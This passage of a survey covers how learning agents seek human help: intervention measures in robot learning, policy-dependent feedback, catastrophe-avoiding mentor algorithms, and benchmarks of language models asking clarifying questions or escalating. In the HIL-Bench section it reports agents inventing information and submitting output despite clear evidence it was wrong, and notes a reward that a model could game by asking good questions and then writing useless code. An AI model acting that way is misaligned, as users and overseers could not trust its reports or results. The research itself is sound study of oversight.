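| Interventions | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 198 | 179 |
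| Tasks the robots completed | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Pairs of cards matched | – | 33 |

The number of interventions fell by only a quarter, but people could do something else the rest of the time. ThriftyDAgger's robots also completed more tasks, probably because it is hard to watch three robots at once.

Novelty and risk, like SPARQ's trigger, can't show that the goal leaves something out. If the goal is only to reach the far side of the room, crossing a rug that the robot has often crossed is neither novel nor risky, but a person watching could still step in. Robot-gated methods save the most attention when the goal is complete, but human-gated methods are most useful when something is missing from it.

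### Measuring the person's time

Robot researchers now often report how much human help their methods need, but they measure it in different ways. Teegavarapu and colleagues report both the number of takeovers and the share of steps under human control. In one test, a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. The person took over 36 times and controlled the robot for 25.2 percent of the steps with the best alternative method, compared with 17 times and 18.1 percent with Q-OIL. Takeovers fell by 53 percent, but the share of steps under human control fell by only 28 percent because each takeover lasted longer. Q-OIL completed the task in half of its test runs, while the alternative did not complete it in any.

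HIL-SERL's interventions changed in the opposite way, from long early in training to short later. Counting only the number of interventions would therefore have understated how much the person's work decreased.

Another approach is to have a model make most of the corrections. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise when a robot was exploring unproductively and return it to a more promising state. This reduced human interventions by 57 percent compared with the best existing methods and raised the average success rate by 8.6 percent. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), measures the proportion of steps that a person controls. It also keeps a human override for safety, so somebody still has to be ready to intervene, and the measure doesn't include the time they spend on standby.

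Fewer interventions can also be a deliberate choice. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that the timing of human help strongly affected learning, and that letting the robot explore within safe limits often worked better than frequent guidance. Under its protocol, the operator completes the first three to five attempts for the robot. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, the operator lets the attempt run out of time, and demonstrates the whole task again only after five failures in a row. Operators found this impractical to follow strictly. A low intervention count under such a protocol is partly due to the instructions, and the operator still has to watch every failed attempt.

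### Feedback that depends on the learner

Both the RLIF penalty and the feedback term in the effective reward treat a person's response as a fixed property of the robot's action. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that people's responses to an action aren't fixed. Participants trained a virtual dog to take the shortest path to a goal without entering a forbidden area. In the first two attempts, some dogs walked through the area, others took an unnecessarily long detour and others took the best path. In the third attempt, every dog took the long detour.

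The participants rated each move from −50 to 50. The first move of the third attempt was always the same, but its average rating was 9.8 if the dog had previously walked through the forbidden area, −18.3 if it had already been taking the detour, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best path. People praised the move when it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that such feedback resembles the advantage function,

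A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the return from following the current policy throughout. Suppose three routes are worth 0, 7 and 10. If the robot nearly always takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of about 7. Once the robot nearly always takes the best route, the middle one has an advantage of about −3, and the best route's own advantage is close to zero. No fixed reward can assign both 7 and −3 to the same route. An agent that treated the feedback as a reward would also find that its best behaviour earned less and less as it improved.

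Their algorithm, COACH, uses the feedback f directly to update the policy:

change in θ = α·f·∇ log π(a | s),

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and α is the learning rate. Positive feedback makes the action more probable, and negative feedback makes it less probable. If the feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum. When praise stops, the policy simply stays as it is.

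"Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback" compares COACH with TAMER, a method that treats feedback as examples of a fixed reward. A wheeled robot using TAMER learned to stay still when it saw a ball, after the trainer gave it many rewards in quick succession. It then learned to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. That reward was smaller than the total of the earlier quick rewards, so it lowered the robot's estimate of the reward for staying still, and the robot moved forward. With COACH, any praise for staying still makes the robot more likely to do it again. COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, although the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how to use COACH well.

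Interventions can depend on the learner's history too. If people step in when progress stalls, as Teegavarapu and colleagues found, the same action in the same state may lead to a penalty after a long delay but not otherwise. Giving the robot a record of its recent progress would help it distinguish these cases. Corrections may also become outdated. A person might steer a clumsy robot around a narrow gap, but expect it to go through once it is skilled enough. If the robot keeps imitating the early correction, it will still take the detour.

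## Asking for help when mistakes cannot be undone

A robot that dirties a rug can learn from a correction afterwards, because somebody can clean the rug. A surgical robot that cuts an artery may not get a second attempt, so a person's help is useful only before the robot acts. An agent in this position has to ask early enough to stay safe, but people will want it to ask less often as it learns.

### Why ordinary guarantees fail

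Most theoretical guarantees in reinforcement learning show that total regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, so the average regret per step falls towards zero. Algorithms usually achieve this by trying every action often enough to find out which is best. This works only if the agent can recover from any mistake.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of a mistake that cannot be undone. An agent earns a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it enters a trap, where it earns 0 forever. In a second environment, a and b are swapped. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart until it acts, so no algorithm can avoid the trap in both.

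Standard theory avoids this problem by assuming that there are no traps, or that the agent starts over after each episode. Another approach measures regret only from the agent's current situation. An agent in a trap then has no further regret, because every action there is equally bad. Kosoy points out that algorithms that keep exploring at random eventually enter every trap they encounter.

A low average regret is also too weak a standard when a single mistake may be one that cannot be undone. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps, an error rate of 0.1 percent. If each mistake has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has only a 0.004 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

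### Multiplying the chances of survival

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. At each step, the agent sees an input x, such as an X-ray, and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, the paper's term for the human oracle. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the agent does the same.

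The payoff μ_t(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is therefore a product:

μ₁(x₁, a₁) × μ₂(x₂, a₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, a_T).

A payoff of 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps gives a product of only 0.37. A single payoff of zero makes the whole product zero, however good the others are.

Regret is the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of the agent's, for the same inputs. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret, not only the average, to approach zero as the run length T grows. Regret normally cannot shrink during a run, so the designer has to choose T in advance and make the agent more cautious from the start for longer runs.

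The agent never sees the payoffs, because in practice people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The agent therefore learns only by imitating the mentor.

### Learning from similar cases

An agent rarely sees exactly the same input twice, so it has to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization. If π_m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any other input x′,

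|μ_t(x, π_m(x)) − μ_t(x, π_m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

Copying the mentor's action from a similar case is almost as safe as asking again. In the paper's example, a doctor ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, and the agent then sees an otherwise identical 3.1 mm spot. If L is 0.05 per millimetre, ignoring the new spot adds at most 0.5 percentage points to the risk.

This assumption is not enough if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent whose number of questions grows sublinearly then has a worst-case regret of at least the order of

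L√(T/(Q + 1)),

where Q is the largest expected number of questions. This grows without limit as T increases. Even if the mentor is perfectly safe, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches zero in the worst case.

The proof divides a line of possible inputs into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous. A separate coin toss for each section decides which is which, so an answer about one section does not help with the others.

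Suppose L is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and an agent asks 100 questions in a million steps. Its questions cover at most 1 percent of the sections. Elsewhere it has to guess, and it guesses wrong about 495,000 times. Each wrong action adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, because the danger cannot rise far within such a short section. Together, these risks leave the agent with about a four in a million chance of avoiding catastrophe.

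### Asking when there is no precedent

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the policies in a class can label in every possible combination. For example, the class of rules "operate if the spot is larger than a certain size" has a VC dimension of 1. If the class is simple by this measure, the inputs also must not be too concentrated in any small region. If it is simple by a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, the inputs can arrive in the worst possible order.

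For a choice between two actions, the algorithm works as follows.

1. The agent gives a weight to each policy in a finite set of candidates, and usually picks one at random in proportion to the weights.
2. At random moments, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
3. Before it follows the chosen policy, it checks whether the mentor took the same action for a sufficiently similar input. If not, it asks.

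The first two steps make mistakes rare, and the third makes each mistake less dangerous. If the agent accepts precedents within distance r, each mistake adds at most Lr to the risk, so the total added risk is at most Lr times the number of mistakes.

Let n be the number of features that describe an input. With suitable settings, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms and constants. For T = 1,000,000 inputs with one feature and L = 1, the agent asks roughly 100,000 questions and makes about 100 mistakes, which each add at most 0.0001 to the risk, for a total of 0.01.

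The algorithm needs both assumptions. Plaut and colleagues show that without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even when the mentor's policy comes from a simple class.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to Markov decision processes, where the agent also has to earn reward. The process may have infinitely many states, the agent may be unable to return to some of them, and nobody resets the agent.

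Regret is the difference between the mentor's and the agent's total rewards when each runs separately from the same starting state. Rewards are between 0 and 1, so if the agent enters a trap on its first step and the mentor doesn't, the agent's regret over T steps can be almost T. The mentor's policy again comes from a learnable class. Local generalization now applies to transitions. Copying the mentor's action from a similar state changes the probability of reaching any set of next states by at most L times the distance between the two states.

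The proof has three steps, called reductions, each of which uses a solution to one problem to solve a harder one.

1. **From constant to occasional feedback.** The starting point is an algorithm that learns to predict the mentor's actions and hears the right answer at every step. The new algorithm asks at random, about k times in T steps, and learns only from those answers. The limit on its mistakes is T/k times the original algorithm's limit over k steps.
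2. **From prediction to avoiding catastrophe.** The agent now also asks when it has no precedent within distance r. The total added risk is at most Lr times the limit on mistakes.
3. **From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.** The algorithm stays the same. If its total added risk is at most R, its regret in reward is at most (T + 1)R.

The last step is surprising because a robot that never leaves its charger may avoid every catastrophe and earn nothing. But the second step limits the added risk for every set of payoffs that satisfies local generalization, and the agent behaves the same way whatever the payoffs are because it never sees them. The limit therefore also holds if "catastrophe" means failing to reach the good states that the mentor's actions would lead to. The agent then has only a small chance of ending up in a worse state, which would lose it at most 1 point of reward in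 each later time step.

With one feature, L = 1 and a million steps, the agent asks roughly 32,000 questions and accepts precedents up to 0.001 away. It makes about 32 mistakes, so R is about 0.032 and the regret is about 32,000 out of a possible million points (again ignoring logarithms and constants). In general, regret and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Both grow more slowly than T, so the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its questions become rarer.

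### What the bounds imply for a price

Neither model includes a query cost. Plaut and colleagues treat regret and the number of questions as separate objectives because it is unclear how to weigh one against the other. If each question has a fixed cost c and the number of questions grows as T^(3/4), the average query cost per step shrinks as c/T^(1/4). The sum of the query costs and the regret in reward is then still sublinear, as it was when observing rewards had a cost.

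The total can still be large. For inputs on a line, Plaut and colleagues describe another algorithm, with exact limits instead of orders of growth. It divides the line into buckets of length 1/g and asks the mentor once in each bucket where an input falls. If many inputs fall in the same bucket, it splits the bucket in two and asks again. The limits are

questions ≤ (D + 4)g and added risk ≤ 2LKT/g².

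D is the distance between the two inputs furthest apart, and K is the number of segments of the line, within each of which the mentor always takes the same action. The added risk is the sum over all steps of the mentor's payoff minus the agent's. If the mentor is perfectly safe, the chance of catastrophe is at most this sum. The table uses D = 1, L = 1, K = 2, g = T^(3/4) and a penalty of 1 per question.

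| Steps | Maximum query cost | Maximum cost per step | Maximum chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.50 | 4% |
| 1 million | 158,000 | 0.16 | 0.4% |
| 100 million | 5 million | 0.05 | 0.04% |

For runs shorter than 625 steps, the limit allows a question at every step. The questions also come mostly at the beginning. If the inputs are spread evenly, an agent with 1,000 buckets asks about 630 questions in its first 1,000 steps, because nearly two thirds of the buckets receive their first input in that period. A person who could easily answer questions at the average rate might be unable to keep up at the start.

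A designer could use fewer buckets. Over 10,000 steps, reducing g from 1,000 to 500 lowers the maximum query cost to 2,500 but raises the maximum chance of catastrophe from 4 to 16 percent. If the actual cost and risk equaled these limits, the extra queries at g = 1,000 would be worthwhile only when a catastrophe lost more than about 21,000 points.

If the loss from a catastrophe is finite, the total cost of asking questions can eventually exceed it. An agent that maximised its return minus that cost would then ask less and accept more risk. A guarantee that the number of questions is sublinear therefore doesn't show that the agent asks the right number for a given cost per question.

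### A safe mentor who is always available

The mentor's performance limits the guarantees. A mentor with a 0.01 percent risk of catastrophe at each step has a 37 percent chance of getting through 10,000 steps safely. With the settings in the table, the bucket algorithm guarantees the agent about a 34 percent chance. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes uses of AI need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid uses for which no such mentor exists.

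The mentor must also follow a fixed policy that depends only on what the agent can see. If a person notices a cat that the agent's sensors miss, they may give different answers in situations that look the same to the agent. The recordings of people controlling robot arms showed that real corrections are less consistent than this model assumes. The person also has to answer before the agent acts, which may be impossible for a driver with half a second to react.

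*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) partly relaxes this assumption. Its agent pays for answers from experts who are not always available, and learns how to correct those answers. The regret bound includes the errors the agent makes while learning the corrections. If a single error cannot be undone, though, the agent may make it before it has learned them.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) replace the mentor with the option to do nothing, which always earns a reward of 0. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent starts with a policy that works well for familiar inputs, and the reward for following it changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

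They prove that some caution is necessary, because an agent that always acts on its first step can have infinite expected regret if extremely unusual inputs are common enough. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret if every input is at distance T from the familiar ones, since acting once could lose about LT and never acting could forgo T points.

Their own algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar inputs, and it stops acting in any part of that region where the evidence shows harm. The region is larger for longer runs. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, regret is sublinear. The algorithm requires a safe way to do nothing, which a car in fast traffic may not have.

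### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

The agents with a mentor don't need to know L, but they need a reliable measure of distance. Suppose the doctor's 3 mm spot is just below the size at which the danger rises sharply. An agent that measures distance by size alone would treat the 3.1 mm spot as familiar and might ignore it without asking. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they describe as a major open problem.

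Even a perfect measure is of limited use when inputs have many features, because the agent needs far more precedents to cover the possibilities. By the orders of growth for Markov decision processes, an agent that takes a million steps asks for help in about 3 percent of them with one feature and 53 percent with ten. With ten features, the rate would not fall to 1 percent until the agent had taken 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded examples could reduce the number of questions considerably. Their algorithm is also too slow for practical use because it must build and compare a very large set of candidate policies.

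In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) report experiments in which they train an agent to detect and avoid irreversible states and to request help when it needs it. In their example, a robot arm pushes an object off a table. A person can put the object back, so the agent can learn from such mistakes, unlike an agent whose first mistake may be fatal.

### Doing better than the mentor

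An agent that only copies its mentor has no incentive to improve on them. Kosoy had earlier proved a regret bound for delegative reinforcement learning that compares the agent with the best possible policy. In this setting, the agent can let an advisor choose an action and observe what happens. The advisor need not be very good, but they must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state they must have at least a small probability of taking an action that is best in the long run.

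The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. It plans by Thompson sampling, drawing a new hypothesis at regular intervals. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor could take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise the agent delegates to the advisor. It also drops hypotheses that have become very unlikely, so that it doesn't have to delegate because of remote possibilities.

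Total regret is of order H^(3/4) and the number of delegations is of order H^(1/4), where H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent plans. With H = 10,000, these are 1,000 points and 10 delegations before constants. In the worst case, the constant in the regret bound grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, which is a factor of 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. That factor alone makes the bound uninformative unless H is above a trillion.

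Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor because it knows the reward function, but this also means that an omission in the reward can mislead it. Suppose the reward leaves out the rug, so that crossing it is the best action under the stated reward. If the advisor occasionally crosses the rug, the agent can learn to cross it every time. If the advisor never crosses it, the theorem no longer applies, because the second condition requires the advisor to sometimes take the best action under the stated reward.

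*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents a pessimistic agent that can avoid some harms its designer never described. The agent performs at least as well as its mentor. With a probability that the designer can set as high as they like, it also avoids causing any unprecedented event up to a chosen level of complexity. For example, if nobody has ever ruined the rug, the agent can avoid ruining it without being told that this would be bad. However, Cohen and Hutter have no practical algorithm for a powerful version of this agent, and computing its behaviour is feasible only when the set of possible environments is very simple.

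## How language models respond to the cost of asking

An instruction to a language model partially specifies a reward in words. Someone who asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won may mean the men's team or the women's. A clarifying question is then a query, and the user is the human oracle. Unlike the robot with the rug, the model has no explicit list of possible meanings with a probability for each, so whether it asks depends largely on its training. Researchers have tried telling the model in the prompt what penalty a question carries, and have trained models on rewards that encourage or discourage questions.

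### A price in the prompt

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put two prices in the prompt, α for each clarifying question and β for each word of the final answer. The reward for a conversation is

accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the final answer).

Accuracy measures how much the words of the answer overlap with those of the correct one, and 100 is a perfect match. The penalty per word, β, matters because the model can guess, ask, or give separate answers for several meanings and let the user pick. If the length of the answer stays the same, a question is worth asking when it raises expected accuracy by more than α points, the penalty for asking. Covering several meanings is worthwhile when it raises accuracy by more than β times the number of extra words.

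Suppose a query has two equally likely meanings, and the model knows the answer to each. Guessing has an expected accuracy of 50, while asking or giving both answers raises it to 100. With α = 20 and β = 5, asking a question subtracts 20 points and the eight extra words needed to give both answers subtract 40, so the model should ask. If β falls to 0.7, the extra words subtract only 5.6 points, and the model should give both answers. If one meaning has a probability of 90 percent, asking or giving both answers adds only 10 points of accuracy over guessing, so with the original α and β the model should guess.

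Berant and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. A second copy played the user and was given the intended meaning. During training, the penalty was 0, 2 or 20 per question and 0.1, 0.7 or 5 per word. The model could ask at most one question. The team repeated the training steps three times.

1. The model holds many conversations about each query, under randomly chosen prices.
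2. For each query and pair of prices, a program groups the conversations by their sequence of moves, such as "ask, then answer". It finds the sequence with the highest average reward across all meanings of the query.
3. From the conversations that followed this sequence, the program keeps the best one for each meaning.
4. The model learns to imitate its own side of these conversations.

The program averages in step 2 because a lucky guess would otherwise look best. With two equally likely meanings and α = 20, and ignoring the penalty for words, a guess earns 100 or 0, which averages 50, while asking always earns 80. Picking the single best conversation would therefore teach the model to guess.

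The table gives results for questions about financial documents that the model could see and the user could not. They are averages over all nine pairs of prices.

| Policy | Reward, ambiguous | Asked, ambiguous | Reward, clear | Asked, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in the prompt, no training | 11.5 | 18% | 42.4 | 5% |
| The same, with written reasoning | 33.0 | 16% | 52.1 | 5% |
| Always answer directly | 42.4 | 0% | 56.9 | 0% |
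| Always ask first | 45.5 | 100% | 46.9 | 100% |
| Trained on the prices | 54.3 | 43% | 65.7 | 21% |
| Best sequence in hindsight | 65.2 | 43% | 71.0 | 16% |

Without training, the model did worse than if it had always answered directly, mainly because it often gave several answers even when the penalty per word was high. Asking for clarification first raised the untrained model's accuracy on ambiguous questions by about 10 points, so on average asking was worthwhile at a penalty of 2 but not 20. On a second set of general-knowledge questions, asking gained only 2 points, because the model often didn't know the answer even after the user had explained the question.

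Prices in the prompt had no useful effect on the untrained model. On the general-knowledge questions, it asked more often as α rose when it answered without written reasoning, and about equally often at every price when it reasoned in writing first. On the financial questions, it didn't respond to the prices with or without written reasoning. After training, the model asked less often as α rose and gave multiple answers less often as β rose.

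When the trained model was given prices it had not seen in training, it asked at rates between those for the neighbouring training prices. This is good evidence that it can interpolate, but little evidence of how it would behave at prices far above 20.

A designer can therefore change how often the trained model asks without retraining it. To limit the average number of questions, the designer could raise α until the model complies, as with a Lagrange multiplier. This method would not work for the untrained model on general knowledge, because raising α would make it ask more questions. Somebody also has to choose α for each user. Berant and colleagues suggest inferring it from users' feedback, but leave this to future work.

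### Requirements that go missing during a task

In a longer task, an agent may discover what is missing only after starting work. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this with 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Annotators created three to five gaps in each task by removing details, making them ambiguous or adding contradictions. One database task requires a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick".

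The agent can call a tool named ask_human(). Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, plays the human. It supplies a missing detail if the agent's question targets one, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models could almost never pass without the tool, which rules out most lucky guesses.

The table shows how often agents passed in at least one of three attempts, first when given every detail and then when they could choose to ask.

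| Model | Database, full information | Database, choice to ask | Software, full information | Software, choice to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The two GPT models asked between one and two questions per task, although the average task had nearly four gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 questions per database task and found 61 percent of the gaps, but a solution fails unless the agent has filled every gap. If an agent found each of four gaps independently with probability 0.61, it would find all four in 14 percent of attempts. It would then succeed at least once in three attempts 36 percent of the time, close to the 39 percent that Trinh and colleagues observed. The answers are therefore useful mainly together,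 like those about two rugs on the same route.

Asking everything at the start would not have worked either. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11 percent of the gaps when it had only the task description, compared with 61 percent when it could also inspect the database.

Agents did not always ask a question when they noticed a problem. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify failures. It labelled 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on database tasks, when it had the tool, as pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information. In eight of these, the agent submitted its output despite clear evidence that it was wrong.

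If a question covers two gaps, the benchmark's simulated human fills only one. A real person would probably answer both parts at once, so an agent might need fewer interruptions in practice.

### Scores of newer models

More recent models do much better. Muse Wonder 1.0 leads Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. GPT 6 Astra scores 65.3. These scores appear to be pass rates over all 300 tasks, with three attempts at each.

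Some of the improvement may come from changes to the test. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 on the leaderboard, but Trinh and colleagues reported 24 percent for the same model. Even compared with 38.3, the best score has doubled. Progress was uneven. Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 scored 38, 42 and 35, with overlapping margins of error, before Claude Opus 5 reached 57.

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, a related software benchmark that Scale Labs also runs. The gap between 99 and 57 percent suggests that weak programming is not the main reason the model fails when requirements are missing. The gap isn't an exact measure of poor judgement about asking, because the two benchmarks use different tasks and agent software.

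### Rewards for relevant questions

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. During a task, the model earns 0.3 for each question that targets an unfilled gap and loses 0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or repeated. If the model thinks a question has probability p of being relevant, its expected reward is

0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) = 0.4p − 0.1.

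This is positive when p is above 25 percent, so the model gains by asking even if nearly three in four of its questions are expected to be irrelevant.

At the end of the task, the model also receives a reward equal to the fraction of gaps it has found. With four gaps, each new gap it finds adds 0.25, which lowers the break-even probability to 0.1/0.65, or about 15 percent. If the designer also subtracted a penalty c for every question, the break-even probability for the step reward alone would be (0.1 + c)/0.4, so a penalty of 0.1 would raise it from 25 to 50 percent.

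This reward differs from Ask-F1, the benchmark's main measure of asking. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions that are relevant) and recall (the share of gaps the agent finds). An agent that finds 80 percent of the gaps with 8 percent precision scores only 14.5 percent.

Suppose a task has four gaps. One agent asks ten questions and finds all four, while another asks two questions and finds two.

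| | Ten questions, four relevant | Two questions, both relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Step rewards | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reward for gaps found | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Total training reward | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Ask-F1 | 57% | 67% |

The first agent scores higher on the training reward but lower on Ask-F1. The training reward suits this benchmark better, because only the first agent can pass. In ordinary work, where two of the gaps might be trivial, eight extra questions could easily take more time than they save.

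The deduction for repeated questions prevents the model from collecting the same reward again, so it cannot gain from the kind of loop in which an agent provokes corrections. However, the reward does not depend on solving the task, so a model could get the maximum by asking four good questions and then writing useless code.

*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training raised Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, and also improved pass rates. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in software tasks, which suggests that it had learned something more general than which database terms are vague. Each test used only 30 tasks, so the exact gains are uncertain.

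*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) went further and left out any penalty for asking. One part of its reward is for writing a reasoning trace and a clarifying question in the right format, and the other is for the question's quality, as judged by a language model. The model's success rate in simulated booking conversations rose from 26 to 46 percent, and the conversations did not get longer. The training conversations deliberately contained ambiguities, so asking was often appropriate. On a clear request, the model would still score higher by asking a well-phrased question than by asking none, because full marks for format require a question.

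### Rewarding both the timing and the content of a question

A relevant question can still be too vague to produce a useful answer. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) therefore introduces CIGAsk, a method that rewards the model for what it learns from the reply. The reward adds two terms to the accuracy of the final answer.

The first term, counterfactual information gain, uses a frozen copy of the model and the correct answer y*:

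IG = log P(y* | conversation with the reply) − log P(y* | conversation without the reply).

If the reply raises the frozen model's probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, IG is log 4, or 1.39. Multiplied by its weight of 0.3, this gives a reward of 0.42. If the user can only respond to a vague question by asking for a more specific one, the probability hardly changes and the reward is close to zero. (Training rescales this term separately from the others, so these numbers show its direction better than its exact influence.)

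This measures the value of information after the fact by comparing the same conversation with and without the answer. It requires someone to know the correct answer during training. The frozen copy keeps the measure stable as the model changes. When Li and colleagues used the current model instead, the model asked about only 23 percent of ambiguous queries and its accuracy fell from 0.795 to 0.607 out of 1.

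The second term is a bonus that depends on whether annotators labelled the query ambiguous.

| | Ambiguous query | Clear query |
|---|---|---|
| Model asks | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Model does not ask | −0.3 | 0 |

If a query is ambiguous with probability p, asking earns an average bonus of 0.3(2p − 1) and not asking earns −0.3p. Asking is better when 2p − 1 > −p, so p must be above one third. The size of the bonus, ρ, cancels out. If the model also earned 0.3 for not asking about a clear query, the break-even point would be one half. Li and colleagues set that reward to zero so that the model would not earn a positive bonus merely for staying silent.

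The model's other rewards shift the break-even point. If asking changes expected accuracy by δ and each question has a price c, a single question is worthwhile when

p > [1 − (δ − c)/ρ]/3.

With ρ = 0.3, a net gain of 0.1 lowers the break-even point to 22 percent and a net loss of 0.1 raises it to 44 percent. A larger ρ makes both effects smaller, so the usefulness of a particular answer affects the model's behavior less. CIGAsk gives the same bonus whether the model asks once or three times, with no separate penalty for each question.

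Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on the same collection of financial questions that Berant and colleagues used. The trained model asked a clarifying question for 87.3 percent of ambiguous queries and 26.0 percent of clear ones. Only about 16 percent of the queries in this collection are ambiguous. In a test with that proportion, the model would ask for clarification on about 14 ambiguous and 22 clear queries in every 100, so about three in five of the conversations in which it asked would not have needed a question.

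Removing each term in turn shows how they divide the work.

| Training | Accuracy | Asked, ambiguous | Asked, clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Information gain only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Bonus only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The bonus makes the model ask more often, and information gain makes its questions more useful. With neither term, the model rarely asked, even though asking carried no penalty. One likely reason is that it never asked before reinforcement learning began, so it had few examples from which to learn that asking helped. Agents that are penalized for observing their reward can likewise observe it too rarely to learn that doing so helps.

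With Gemma 2 9B, the model in Berant and colleagues' experiments, CIGAsk asked a question for 81.3 percent of ambiguous queries and 3.1 percent of clear ones. Berant and colleagues' trained model did so for 43 and 21 percent, but its rates are averages over several prices for asking, including a price of 20, at which it was supposed to avoid most questions. Li and colleagues ran each training setup only once, so some of the differences between versions may be due to chance.

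### Thresholds that nobody chose

A language model that is given no cost for asking a person still behaves as if it had been given one. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured this for decisions such as whether to approve a loan or label a comment toxic. The model makes a prediction, then either acts on it or escalates, passing the decision to a person.

Let p be the probability that the prediction is right, c_w the cost of a wrong action and c_l the cost of the person's labour. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_w, and escalating costs c_l, so the model should escalate when

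p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

If the cost of a mistake, c_w, is four times the cost of escalation, the model should escalate when its probability of being right, p, is below 75 percent. This is the value-of-information rule again, because asking a person who is always right saves (1 − p)c_w on average.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a simple prediction rule was for each type of case, without mentioning any costs. They used the responses to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. The last column gives the ratio c_w/c_l for which this threshold would be optimal.

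| Model | Implicit threshold | Ratio at which it is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

The right threshold depends on the costs, so none of these is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same developer, would get an agent that treats mistakes as about five times as costly as the old one did. A threshold over 100 percent means the fitted line predicts frequent escalation even when the agent's prediction is certain to be right.

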